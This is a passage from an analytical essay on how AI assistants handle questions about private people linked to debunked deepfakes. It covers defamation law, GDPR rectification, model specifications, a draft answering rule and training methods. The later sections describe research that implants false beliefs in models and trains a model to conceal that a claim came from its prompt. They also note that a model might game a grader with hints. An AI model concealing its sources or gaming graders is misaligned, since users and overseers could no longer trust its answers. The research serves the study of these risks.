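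A correction may not be enough if readers are likely to miss it. Lord Nicholls, one of the judges, warned that newspapers that print such headlines are "playing with fire", because an ordinary reader might not get as far as an explanation in small type or on a later page. In the American case *Kaelin v. Globe Communications* (1998), a tabloid announced on its front page that the police thought Kato Kaelin, a witness in the O. J. Simpson murder trial, "did it". The story made clear that the suspicion was about perjury, but it started on page 17. A federal appeals court ruled that a jury could find the headline defamatory despite the story.

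### An answer that opens with the allegation

Suppose a user asks about the pharmacist from the hypothetical insulin video, and the assistant replies:

> A viral clip shows a pharmacist laughing as she refuses insulin to a diabetic customer. The pharmacy's camera footage proves this never happened, and police say software generated the clip.

The first sentence is a plain accusation if read alone. Under *Charleston*, an English court would read it together with the second sentence, which anyone reading a two-sentence answer will reach. The pharmacist would therefore probably lose a defamation suit over the answer in England, and American courts would probably reach the same result by reading the answer in context.

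The display can change that. A search page may show only the first line until the user clicks to expand it, and a listener can interrupt a voice assistant halfway through. The first sentence then works more like the front page in *Kaelin*. A developer can avoid the problem by changing the order:

> The viral clip of a pharmacist refusing insulin is fake. The pharmacy's camera footage shows it never happened, and police say software generated the clip.

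A user who reads only the first sentence now gets accurate information. That may be a better reason to put the fact first than any effect of the order on people's beliefs, which Swire-Thompson and colleagues found to be limited.

An answer can also defame someone when every sentence in it is true, which lawyers call defamation by implication. *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols* (1978), which Adams cites on damages, is a leading case on this. A Memphis newspaper accurately reported that a woman had shot Mrs Nichols after finding her own husband at the Nichols home, but left out that Mr Nichols and two neighbours were there too. Without that detail, the report implied that Mrs Nichols and the woman's husband were having an affair. Tennessee's Supreme Court held that the literal truth of the individual statements was no defence if the article as a whole conveyed something false.

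An assistant could easily do the same to the Pikesville principal:

> In January 2024 a recording of racist remarks in his voice went viral. The school system later removed him from Pikesville High.

Both sentences are defensible, since the voice was a clone of his and he did leave the school, but together they suggest that he lost his post for making the remarks. Many American courts would also want evidence that the publisher intended or endorsed that implication, and it is unclear how this requirement would apply to a sentence that no human wrote. A developer should still treat such an answer as false, because it has the same effect on the reader as a lie.

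A correction that fully clears its subject can defame somebody else, as "the accuser lied" would in the Talarico case. It is less clear whether saying that the Pikesville athletic director admitted making the recording would be defamatory. American law tolerates small inaccuracies if the substance of a statement is true, and a court might consider this one small because he was convicted. The accurate wording is just as short, so an assistant has no reason to take the risk.

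Defamation law would not help the woman in Assam if an AI assistant correctly said that a former partner had used AI to put her face on explicit pictures. Her objection would be that the answer exposed her, which is a matter for privacy law.

### The European accuracy rule and the Holmen complaint

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including false information. The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data, must keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. A person can ask the controller to correct inaccurate data and, in some circumstances, to erase data. They can also have incomplete data completed, which is useful to someone tied to a fake recording because the missing fact is often that the recording is not real. The right to erasure does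 not apply where the information is necessary for freedom of expression. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT in August 2024 who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. ChatGPT invented the story but correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. In March 2025, noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the false output and adjust the model.

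Holmen would have had a weak defamation case in the United States, because defamation requires that a false statement reach someone other than its subject, and he may have been the only person who saw the answer. The GDPR has no such requirement, so he could complain before anyone else saw it.

A task force of European regulators wrote in May 2024 that users are likely to take what ChatGPT tells them about people as accurate, and that warning them about errors is not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. This was a preliminary view, not a ruling, but it is nearly the opposite of the reasoning about disclaimers in *Walters*.

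By the time noyb filed the complaint, OpenAI had added web search to ChatGPT, and the chatbot no longer repeated the story when asked about Holmen. noyb argued that the false data could still be in the model. No regulator had published a decision on the complaint by the end of 2025. Part of the delay in such cases comes from jurisdiction. OpenAI has an Irish subsidiary, which would normally make Ireland's regulator responsible, so noyb directed the complaint at the American company to keep the case in Norway.

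### Two rulings by the EU's highest court

The Court of Justice of the European Union has not decided how the accuracy rule applies to language models, but two of its rulings on other services are relevant. In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), two managers of investment companies asked Google to stop listing articles about them that they said were false, and to remove thumbnail photos of them from its image results. Google replied that it couldn't tell whether the articles were accurate.

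The court held that a person making such a request has to provide evidence that the information, or a more than minor part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. They don't need to win a lawsuit against the publisher first. Google doesn't have to investigate the facts, but it must remove the link once the evidence makes the inaccuracy obvious. If Google learns that a court or regulator is considering whether the information is accurate, it has to add a warning to the search result. For photographs, Google has to weigh how informative the picture is apart from the article it came from, taking into account any text shown with the picture.

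This test works fairly well for debunked media. The French civil servant whom Storm-1516 impersonated could send Google the NewsGuard investigation and ask it to delist pages that present the video as real. On the first day, when he had only his own denial, his request might have failed. The ruling also wouldn't help him delist a fact-check that names him if everything in it is accurate. He would need a different argument, such as that naming him adds little to the fact-check and harms him disproportionately.

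In *Russmedia* (2025), an anonymous user of a Romanian classified advertising website had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. The court held that the site's operator and the user were both controllers of the personal data in the advertisement. Before publishing advertisements that contain sensitive data, the operator had to check that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent. The EU's liability exemption for companies that host other people's content did not relieve the operator of these duties.

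The woman's position resembles that of the homemaker in Assam, and the court recognised that even prompt removal of such material can be too late. It is uncertain how far the ruling applies beyond marketplaces. An assistant's developer has more control over an answer than a website has over a user's advertisement, which suggests that the developer should have at least as much responsibility. But it would be hard for an assistant to verify consent before each sentence about a person, and a court could decide that the duty depends on what is practical.

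### What erasing a person from a model could mean

Unlike a search engine, which can delete a link, a language model has no separate record of Holmen to delete, so a regulator that ordered a developer to "erase" someone could mean several things.

It could mean deleting documents about the person from the training data for future models, which would leave the current model unchanged. Deletion would also have done little for Holmen, because no document described him as a murderer. The model generated that claim and combined it with accurate details about him.

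The order could instead require an output filter that blocks the person's name, like the one Microsoft used for the German court reporter. A filter works immediately, but it leaves the model unchanged and also blocks true statements. In an earlier complaint, made in Austria in 2024 over a wrong date of birth, noyb reported that OpenAI said it could block information about the complainant but could not correct the date alone.

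Retraining the model without the person's data would be more thorough but extremely expensive. Researchers are also developing ways to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, with mixed success.

European regulators disagree about whether the law requires any change to the model itself. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, because it contains only fragments of words and the relations between them. On this view, people have rights over what an assistant tells users about them, but not over the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, took a stricter view that December. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting the data from it, or of obtaining them through ordinary questions, is insignificant, and that regulators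 have to assess this case by case. A model that outputs a private man's home town and the number of his children would be unlikely to meet that standard.

Even complete erasure might not help someone tied to a fake. If a developer removed everything its model had learned about the French civil servant, a user who had seen the video could still type his name. An assistant with web search would read whatever pages it found, without what the model had learned about the debunking. Rectification would probably help him more, because the assistant would then tell users who ask about the video that it is fake. The homemaker in Assam has a much stronger reason to want erasure, because she gains nothing from a correction under her own name.

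## Written rules for assistants and what they imply here

Courts and regulators usually act only after an assistant has made a false statement about someone. A developer can try to prevent such statements with a behaviour specification, a written description of how its model should behave. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model, Claude. Both contain principles on honesty and privacy, but the model still has to interpret them when asked about a person tied to a debunked fake.

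### What OpenAI's rules cover

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* describes the first edition, from 2024, which had a rule headed "Protect people's privacy" and a default headed "Express uncertainty". The newest edition came out on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists its values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, which could cover the person a user asks about as well as the user.

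Neither Newsroom America nor Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, mentions a rule on debunked media or on identifying people from images. The model would have to rely on the general values. OpenAI partly intends this. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it says it wants models to use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation.

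The list of risks in the October 2025 edition came closer to the problem. It gave "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of an error that social media might amplify (OpenAI, 2025). The remedies included avoiding factual mistakes and expressing uncertainty, which would help someone like the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT described as a murderer. They would do little for the assistant principal in Maryland, because a completely accurate answer can still make the recording the first thing strangers learn about her.

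The same edition committed OpenAI to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI". Read literally, this protects users, and the homemaker in Assam never interacted with an AI. The 2026 edition seems to go further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information" when it describes what its highest-level rules should prevent. Users and developers can't override those rules. He thinks the change of emphasis is a mistake, though he finds most of the key elements in both editions. The new emphasis also leaves open whether a name counts as private once newspapers have printed it.

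The passage most relevant to unprompted mentions is in a new section on context. A model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available", as Cornelißen quotes it. The model should weigh the benefit against risks such as outdated information, misinterpretation and the wrong audience. The section covers tool results as well as memories of earlier chats, so it might apply to web pages the model has retrieved, although the examples Cornelißen gives concern users' own affairs. In one, a user has told the model she is pregnant, and it must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. OpenAI calls the principle contextual integrity, which is also the name of Nissenbaum's theory.

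According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". Questions about invented people have such premises. The update also added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A model that can't tell whether a picture is AI-generated should admit that limit, which ChatGPT did not do when it called the fake picture of the Bondi survivor real.

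### Anthropic's and Google's approaches

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action and contrasts them with Anthropic's emphasis on Claude's character and virtue. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 includes individual privacy among many values for Claude to weigh. Claude should also share relevant information by default, unless something outweighs this, such as a danger to third parties. The constitution has no specific rule on debunked media. If someone asked about the assistant principal, a model following it would have to weigh privacy against sharing relevant information when deciding whether to mention the Pikesville recording, with no instruction on which should take priority.

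In 2025, Google's guidelines for its Gemini app covered inaccuracies that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, but did not list harm to reputation.

The model's judgement would be enough for many questions, but OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a good reason to write some policies down. A model can rely only on what it observes in the current conversation, and it rarely has information about the user's situation or intentions. Even a more capable model couldn't tell from a bare name whether the user had heard a rumour. If the answer depends on a guess, two people who ask the same question may get different answers for no good reason.

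A written rule is useful only if it settles hard cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases.

### The four policies

Declining to discuss a private individual is the simplest policy to apply. The assistant doesn't have to judge whether a clip is fake, how the person is linked to it or why the user is asking, so it can't get these wrong. Declining also adds nothing to what people can find under the person's name. For guesses about the woman in Assam, it is the only safe reply.

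In most other cases, though, a refusal can look like a confirmation. If an assistant declines 90% of questions about people tied to a scandal or hoax and 5% of questions about everyone else, a user who thought there was a 20% chance that a new neighbour was tied to one should raise that to about 82% after a refusal. The user can't tell whether it was a scandal or a hoax, and may well assume it was a scandal. Someone who already believes a rumour will go on believing it after a refusal.

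The assistant could also say that the clip is fake and leave the person out. The best evidence is often about the clip, and many users only want to know whether it is real. This worked well for the AI-made influencer.

A fake clip doesn't always mean the allegation is false. In the Minneapolis case, a user could accept that the unmasked face was fake and still believe that the gun-shop owner fired the gun. Anyone who asks whether a particular person did something needs an answer about that person.

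A brief correction mentions the allegation once, and most users will read all of it, even on a phone. The gun-shop owner would probably most want a suspicious stranger to hear that "he has no connection with the shooting."

A short, confident answer does a lot of damage when it is wrong, especially when it dismisses a genuine recording. Nyhan and Reifler found that even a correct denial may repair only part of the harm. The assistant can often do better by citing a source and, if investigators have established it, explaining why somebody made the fake.

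One reason to give a full, sourced account is that the user can check it. A parent deciding whether to trust a school, or a reporter writing about one, reasonably wants more than an assurance. A full account also leaves room to be fair to the person who made the fake, since details such as an Alford plea take more than a few words to explain.

A full account can also define a person by the hoax. If five of the six paragraphs in an answer about the Maryland principal concern the recording, the reader will remember him as the man in the recording, even if every sentence clears him. A longer answer also tends to bring in other private people, and the model has more chances to confuse one court case with another.

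None of the four approaches works in every case. If the user has raised the fake, it is usually best to start with a brief correction, and the assistant can give the full account on request. If the user asks only about the clip, the assistant needn't identify anyone private. It is best to refuse only when a request involves intimate images or an attempt to find someone.

### A draft rule

No company has adopted the rule below. It is a synthesis of the cases and evidence so far, written as instructions to an assistant.

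1. **Evidence.** Call something fabricated only if you can cite an official finding, a fact-check that sets out its evidence, or a denial with independent support, such as an original recording. A detector's score, your own impression of a picture and a lack of news coverage are not enough. Without better evidence, report who says what and how recent your information is.
2. **The person.** Look for evidence about the person as well as the clip. Use an occupation or place to check that the evidence concerns the right person.
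3. **Wording.** Start with what is true. Mention the allegation once, and leave out details the user doesn't need. Say who made the fake only if there is published evidence, attribute the claim, and give the exact legal status of any case.
4. **Names.** Don't supply a private individual's name if the user hasn't given it. Describe the person by role. You may name public figures, people whom officials have publicly credited with a good act, and officials whose use of public power is at issue, once reliable reports have identified them.
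5. **Unprompted mentions.** If the user asks an open question about a private individual, leave the fake out, with two exceptions. Mention it briefly for 30 days after a debunking, or after a debunked fake starts spreading again. Also mention it if the person is the main figure in a widely reported case and has spoken about it publicly, beyond simply denying it. If a plain fact about the person contradicts the fake, state that fact instead. Don't volunteer an accusation that nobody has proved or debunked, and never claim to have found nothing else.
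6. **Intimate images.** Don't confirm, rule out or volunteer anyone's connection with them, and give the same reply to every name. Don't help anyone find the images or the person. This clause overrides the others.
7. **The person concerned.** If users say the fake is about them, help them respond to it, but don't reveal anything you would withhold from a stranger.

The table applies the rule to private individuals after a solid debunking and outside the 30-day period.

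| Link role | "Tell me about this person" | "Did this person do it?" | "Who is in this?" or "Who made it?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonated | Leave the fake out, unless they are the main figure and have discussed it publicly | No, someone copied their face, voice or name | Describe them by role |
| Depicted | Leave the fake out | No, it only uses their appearance | Don't identify the face |
| Named in passing | Leave the fake out | No, the scene never took place | Say that the scene is invented |
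| Misidentified | Leave the fake out | No, they have no connection with it | Don't offer their name |
| Maker | Include a conviction if it is a main reason the public knows them | State the suspicion, charge or conviction exactly | Describe them by role, or say that nobody has established who it was |
| Invented person | Say that the fake invented them, and ask if the user means someone else | No, this person doesn't exist | Say that the person doesn't exist |
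| Shown in intimate images | Leave the images out | Neither confirm nor rule it out | Decline |

The 30-day period is a guess at the time during which most people who ask will have seen the fake. A developer with data on what users ask could choose a better figure, or a different one for each case. For the Maryland assistant principal, the period would have run until 25 May 2024. After that, the assistant would have left out any mention of the recording unless it began to spread again.

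Some of these clauses should be harder to change than others. OpenAI separates hard rules, which nobody using the model can override, from defaults, which can be overridden. OpenAI's March 2026 explanation treats truthfulness as a default that a user can set aside with an explicit instruction. That makes sense when a user wants a ghost story, but less sense for accuracy about the real former student in the Talarico case, who never agreed to let a stranger waive it. Other parts of the Spec may well protect him, but a rule on debunked media should make that protection explicit. The clause on intimate images should also be a hard rule. Length can remain a default, so that a fact-checking service could ask for full accounts every time.

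The rule also has to cover indirect disclosure. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has added a note that its model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. Linking to a headline that contains a withheld name would be a similar evasion. The app may display sources automatically, however, so the model may not control which headlines appear. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec describes the model and not the entire product, so the people who design the source list would also need to follow the rule.

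### When the user is the person concerned

If the assistant principal herself asks about the recording, the main reason for leaving it out no longer applies, because she already knows about it. She may want the full account, with links she can send to an employer. The assistant can also help her write to a developer whose product gets the story wrong. It can't verify who she is, but it doesn't need to as long as it uses only what it would tell anyone who mentioned the recording.

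The assistant shouldn't bring the subject into other work. If she later asks for a cover letter, it should leave out the recording unless she wants it included, for much the same reason that it should leave the pregnant user's news out of a message to her colleagues.

She might also ask the assistant to stop mentioning the recording to other people. The assistant normally can't use her conversation to change what it tells others, and it should tell her so. Cornelißen notes that under OpenAI's Spec, the model may not claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows it has. A false promise would be especially harmful here, because she might stop looking for help elsewhere.

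### An employer vetting an applicant

A hospital manager gives an assistant the name of an applicant for a nursing job and asks, "Any red flags?" Three years earlier, commenters wrongly identified the applicant as the nurse mocking a dying patient in a fabricated clip. Fact-checkers debunked both the clip and the identification.

The manager hasn't mentioned the clip, but has asked for anything that might count against the applicant. "I found no evidence of misconduct" would be true. The manager may still search the web, find the clip under her name and reject her without asking about it. A better answer would prepare the manager for this:

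> I found no evidence of misconduct. You may come across an AI-generated clip of a nurse mocking a patient, with this applicant's name attached. Fact-checkers found that she has no connection to it.

The applicant could reasonably object to the correction, since a manager with 40 similar candidates can easily choose one who has no story attached. Correcting the story still seems better, mainly because employers often search for applicants anyway, and she won't be there to explain. If the manager asks only for a summary of her qualifications, the assistant should leave the clip out.

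The answer changes again if the employer uses software to screen 200 applicants and put the results in a spreadsheet. If a cell says "linked to deepfake, debunked", somebody who mentions it in a meeting will probably leave out "debunked". Nothing about the clip should go into a risk score or a summary table, because a debunked fake isn't a risk and the people reading the table won't see the explanation.

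### A disputed debunk

In a recording now circulating, a landlord seems to tell his letting agent to turn away families with children. He says it is AI-generated. A laboratory he hired reports signs of editing, but a specialist consulted by a local newspaper finds none. The police haven't investigated.

This recording isn't debunked under the first clause. A laboratory's work gives the landlord's denial some support, but he paid for that work and another specialist disagrees. The assistant should report the dispute, including who paid the laboratory, without favouring either side. "A recording that he says is fake" is fairer than "the alleged deepfake", which favours the landlord, or "the leaked recording", which favours his critics.

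The assistant doesn't need to mention the accusation when asked an open question about the landlord, because nobody has proved or debunked it. But a prospective tenant who asks, "Does he rent to families?" has raised the subject, so the assistant should tell them about the recording and the dispute. Any families he did turn away would have a strong interest in other people knowing.

If the recording were of a police officer and his own force declared it fake, the force's statement would count as an official finding under the draft's first clause, even though the force has an obvious interest in the result. The clause therefore needs to specify that an official finding counts only if it comes from a body with no stake in the answer or if outsiders can check the evidence. The police finding in Pikesville passes this test because the force was investigating a school rather than itself.

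### A hoax ten years old

In 2016, a fabricated news page accused a teenage volunteer of poisoning dogs at an animal shelter. The shelter's records showed that no dogs had died, and a local newspaper debunked the story. The volunteer is now 27 and works as an accountant.

If someone asks only who she is, the assistant should describe her as an accountant, if it says anything at all. The hoax is old, concerns her childhood and has no bearing on her work. If someone asks about the hoax without naming her, the assistant can explain it without her name. If someone asks whether she poisoned the dogs, the assistant should still answer with a clear "no", however much time has passed.

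The evidence may be harder to find by then, because the newspaper could have closed and taken its website offline while copies of the fake page survive on forums. An assistant that searched the web would find the accusation but no debunking, the same data void that existed on the first day. It should look for an archived copy of the newspaper's article before describing the accusation as unconfirmed. It would help if developers and people who have won a correction saved a copy of it.

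The maker is a harder case. If another teenager wrote the page and a court convicted him, the table's rule is to include the conviction if it is a main reason the public knows him. After ten years, the conviction may be the only thing about him online, but that could be because he has lived quietly since. Many legal systems limit the effect of old or juvenile convictions for good reason. For someone who made a hoax as a child, the better default is probably to leave the conviction out of an answer to an open question, even though the same rule would mean including the Pikesville athletic director's conviction.

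### Where people would still choose differently

Someone who gives more weight to the user's freedom would object to leaving the fake out at all. OpenAI's new Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A user who asks about the assistant principal may want the most widely reported fact about her, and the assistant withholds it on a guess. But the user can still ask a second question, while the assistant principal has no say in the conversation. How much the chance to ask again matters depends on how many users would think to do so, and nobody seems to have measured this.

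Others would let the person decide. A developer could let people tied to a debunked fake choose between a brief mention and silence, and apply that choice to every answer. This would respect both people who want the correction to reach everyone and people who want to be left alone. But the developer would have to verify their identity and keep a list of hoax victims, which someone might steal. It would also have to refuse some requests, because someone convicted of making a fake would presumably choose silence.

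People who prefer Anthropic's approach might reject any fixed rule. The 30-day limit treats day 29 and day 31 differently, although nothing important has changed for the person, and an assistant with good judgement could detect that a rumour was fading early or lasting unusually long. It could also misjudge this, and without a written clause to point to, the person harmed would find it hard to show that the assistant had done anything wrong.

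## Training an assistant to follow such a rule

A written rule affects a model only if a developer trains the model on it or gives it to the model during a conversation. Training also has to counteract what the model has already learned from the web.

### From written rule to behaviour

The most direct method is to train the model on example conversations. People, or another model, write questions with answers that follow the rule. The developer then fine-tunes the model on them, which means continuing its training on this smaller, chosen set of texts so that it becomes more likely to answer in the same way.

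In preference training, the developer supplies a better and a worse answer to the same question, and the model becomes more likely to produce the better one. In reward training, the model writes its own answers and a grader, often another model with the rule in its prompt, scores them. Kalai and colleagues note that such training has made models less prone to conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

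The grader's instructions need careful wording. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used reward training to stop a small model from revealing that it had taken a claim from its prompt. The model wrote eight answers to each question. A judge read each answer and the model's reasoning, then gave the answer 1 point if it treated the claim as true without mentioning the prompt, and 0 otherwise. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may have learned only to avoid mentioning the prompt.

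For the rule on debunked fakes, the judge should probably score only the final answer, because the model has to think about the fake to leave it out. The judge should also penalise hints at the fake. A model that earned points just for not mentioning the insulin clip might write that the pharmacist "has faced controversy online", which is worse than an open correction.

A developer can also give the model the rule along with a question and have it reason about which clauses apply before it answers. The developer then trains the model to give the same answers without the rule in the prompt. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) describes a general version of this method, called in-context distillation, in which a "teacher" copy of the model is given an instruction and a "student" copy learns to match its outputs without that instruction. This training should help most where clauses conflict,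 as when a user asks an open question about a woman whose face appears in fabricated intimate images.

The quickest method is a system prompt, which is text that the developer places before the user's first message. It can be changed in minutes, so it suits details such as today's date or the length of the 30-day period. But users may find it easier to argue a model out of something it has only read in a prompt. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts through persuasive system prompts, and the model often abandoned them when challenged. It mostly kept the false facts that they had trained into it. They tested facts rather than rules of conduct, so their results are only a reason for caution about relying on a prompt.

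### One training example

Suppose police confirmed four months ago that the insulin clip was fake. A user enters the pharmacist's full name and asks, "Tell me about her." The search results in the prompt are a professional register, a page about first-aid classes, and three news stories about the clip. She has never discussed the clip publicly.

The good answer is:

> She is a licensed pharmacist who also teaches first-aid classes. Is there something in particular you'd like to know about her?

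The bad answer is:

> She is a pharmacist best known for a viral clip that seemed to show her refusing insulin to a customer and laughing. Police confirmed that the clip was AI-generated.

The grader's reason might read: "Both answers are accurate. The bad one introduces a private person through something she never did, even though the user didn't mention the clip and the 30 days are over. The good one isn't presented as complete, and the user can still ask about the clip."

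This example alone could teach the model never to mention the clip, so the training data also needs close variants with different correct answers. If only ten days have passed, the answer should mention the clip briefly. If the user asks whether she refused someone insulin, the answer should start with the correction. Sutradhar and Roger had a similar problem when their model began mentioning the marked part of its prompt where it wasn't relevant. They added ordinary questions with that part empty, missing or filled with an unrelated fact.

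The examples should also cover many different people and hoaxes. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, extra documents about the same fact stopped helping much after about 100, while adding new facts kept improving results on facts the model had never seen. They were training a different behaviour, but an assistant would probably learn the rule better from examples about a thousand invented people than from a thousand rewordings of the pharmacist's case. The people should be invented because examples about real ones would put their names beside allegations again.

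### How a debunking can teach the wrong lesson

A language model learns by predicting text, so even a debunking gives it practice at predicting the allegation. In the sentence "The pharmacist did not refuse insulin to a diabetic customer and laugh", nearly every word after "pharmacist" belongs to the false story, and only "not" contradicts it.

Penman tested whether stronger warnings help. He fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on roughly 10,000 documents about an invented dentist in Portland, mixed with ordinary text. In one version, he added warnings before and after each document that its contents were untrue. When he then asked about the dentist, the model trained without the warnings treated the story as false in 30% of answers, and the model trained with them never did. The 30% figure is imprecise, so the warnings may not have made things worse, but they clearly didn't help. With 24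 invented novelists, the model treated the stories as false in 1% of answers, with or without the warnings.

Slocum and colleagues found much the same in the larger Llama model. They trained it on 40,000 documents for each false claim and added disclaimers, some of which listed exactly what was untrue. The disclaimers weakened the model's belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, but had little or no effect on plausible ones. A fake about a private individual is nearly always plausible. Making the people and institutions in the documents look more or less credible also had little effect. Yet models easily identified the disclaimers when asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy.

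Computer code shows a similar pattern. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on insecure code labelled "DO NOT USE". The model then produced insecure code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% after training on the same code without labels and 16.7% before any of this training. Training on prose that explained the flaws without showing the code raised the rate only to 33.3%. Code is very different from biography, but this hints that a debunking may do less damage in training if it describes a fake briefly instead of reproducing it.

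Rewriting a false document seems to work better than labelling it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, 183 people had faced some form of legal action, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. A model trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

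They also varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct figure of 24 but called the cases "arrests for arson" still produced false claims about arrests in 58.3% of answers. Passages that described the cases as charges produced no such claims, even with the inflated figure. A news story that corrects the date or place of an invented incident but not the accusation itself could likewise produce false claims.

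Training on the truth afterwards may not fully repair the damage. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false capital cities and then on the real ones. It chose the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But when a simple program used the model's yes-or-no answers to pick the capital from eight cards, it succeeded only 10.8% of the time, worse than chance. Models that had never been trained on the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same training on the real ones. The result comes from one model, but developers should take seriously the possibility that a retrained assistant might correctly deny that a nurse mocked a patient and still rank her lower when an employer asks it to compare applicants.

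Penman did find training methods that worked. In-context distillation got the model to treat the dentist's story as false in every answer, though it needed new questions and teacher answers for each subject. His own method, which alters the training signal instead of the text, got the model to do so in 76% of answers. Another version, which taught the model that researchers had planted the story, reached 90%. That model often mentioned the planting when asked about the dentist, but never in answer to neutral questions. If this holds for larger models, a developer could teach a model that a clip is fake without making it mention the clip in unrelated answers.

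### False claims in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would accept any claim placed in a marked slot in its prompt, so that safety researchers could see how it behaves when it believes something untrue. They generated about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas and wrote documents that treated each one as true. They then trained Qwen3-8B to generate a document about whichever fact was in the slot.

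To test the model, they filled the slot with facts it had never seen and counted the answers that acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time, rising to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the method worked less well on false facts from two public datasets. When challenged, the model also gave up these beliefs more easily than models trained on one particular falsehood did.

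The original model's behaviour matters most for an assistant that searches the web. When the model went along with a false fact, it almost always said where the fact had come from, which lets a user distinguish "one page claims that she refused insulin" from a claim the assistant makes itself. Sutradhar and Roger deliberately removed this habit through training, for research, but a developer whose graders prefer smooth, confident answers might weaken it by accident. Graders should therefore reward an answer for naming the source of an accusation.

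### What this says about ordinary pretraining

None of the fine-tuning experiments reproduces pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training. The experiments trained already pretrained models intensively on a few claims, while pretraining covers thousands of topics in documents that often contradict one another.

In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models usually adopted false claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The pharmacist might appear in a few dozen, which may be too few to leave any firm belief about her. But models also adopted plausible claims after seeing a smaller set of documents many times, and websites often copy viral stories, so a model could see the same claims about her repeatedly.

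Evidence from ordinary pretraining mainly concerns retracted research. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access about 161 high-profile retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examines one likely reason, that public training datasets still contain uncorrected versions of texts.

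Thelwall's result shows that models often miss a correction, but not that they learned the falsehood from the correction. A retraction notice also often appears separately from the article, while a debunking usually describes the fake and rejects it on the same page. A direct test would pretrain two models on the same text, except that only one set would include debunkings, and ask both about the people involved. None of these studies ran such a test.

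### How sure an assistant should be

Training can also change how readily a model answers when it is unsure. To stop benchmarks from rewarding guesses, Kalai and colleagues propose giving the model a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points.

If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

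p − (1−p) × t/(1−t).

This is above zero only when p(1−t) > (1−p)t. Cancelling −pt from both sides leaves p > t, so answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence is above the threshold. A wrong answer loses 1 point when t = 0.5 and 9 points when t = 0.9.

| Chance of being right | Expected score at t = 0.5 | Expected score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | −5.0 |
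| 60% | +0.2 | −3.0 |
| 80% | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| 95% | +0.9 | +0.5 |

A model that is 80% confident should answer under the lower threshold and abstain under the higher one. The lower threshold may be fine for a question about the year a bridge opened. An accusation against a private individual needs a much higher one, because the harm falls on someone outside the conversation who can't correct it. If a developer thinks a false accusation does 99 times as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold is 99%. Even then, if the model were exactly 99% sure each time, one in every 100 of its accusations would be false.

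The formula gives no penalty for "I don't know", but that answer can harm someone the evidence clears. If the gun-shop owner's accusers ask whether he shot Renee Good, an assistant that abstains leaves the rumour uncorrected. Suppose abstaining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9. Answering then scores better than abstaining when p − 9(1−p) is greater than −1, which lowers the threshold from 90% to 80%. So a developer could reasonably require less certainty for clearing a private person than for accusing one. The threshold should still be high, since some recordings are genuine.

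Kalai and colleagues say a penalty would ideally reflect real-world harm, but they consider this impractical for general benchmarks because the harm depends on the problem and the users. Setting such a penalty is more manageable for a single kind of question, such as questions about accusations against private people. They also point out that a model can express uncertainty by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question. An assistant that isn't sure enough to accuse someone can still report who made the accusation and whether anyone has confirmed it.

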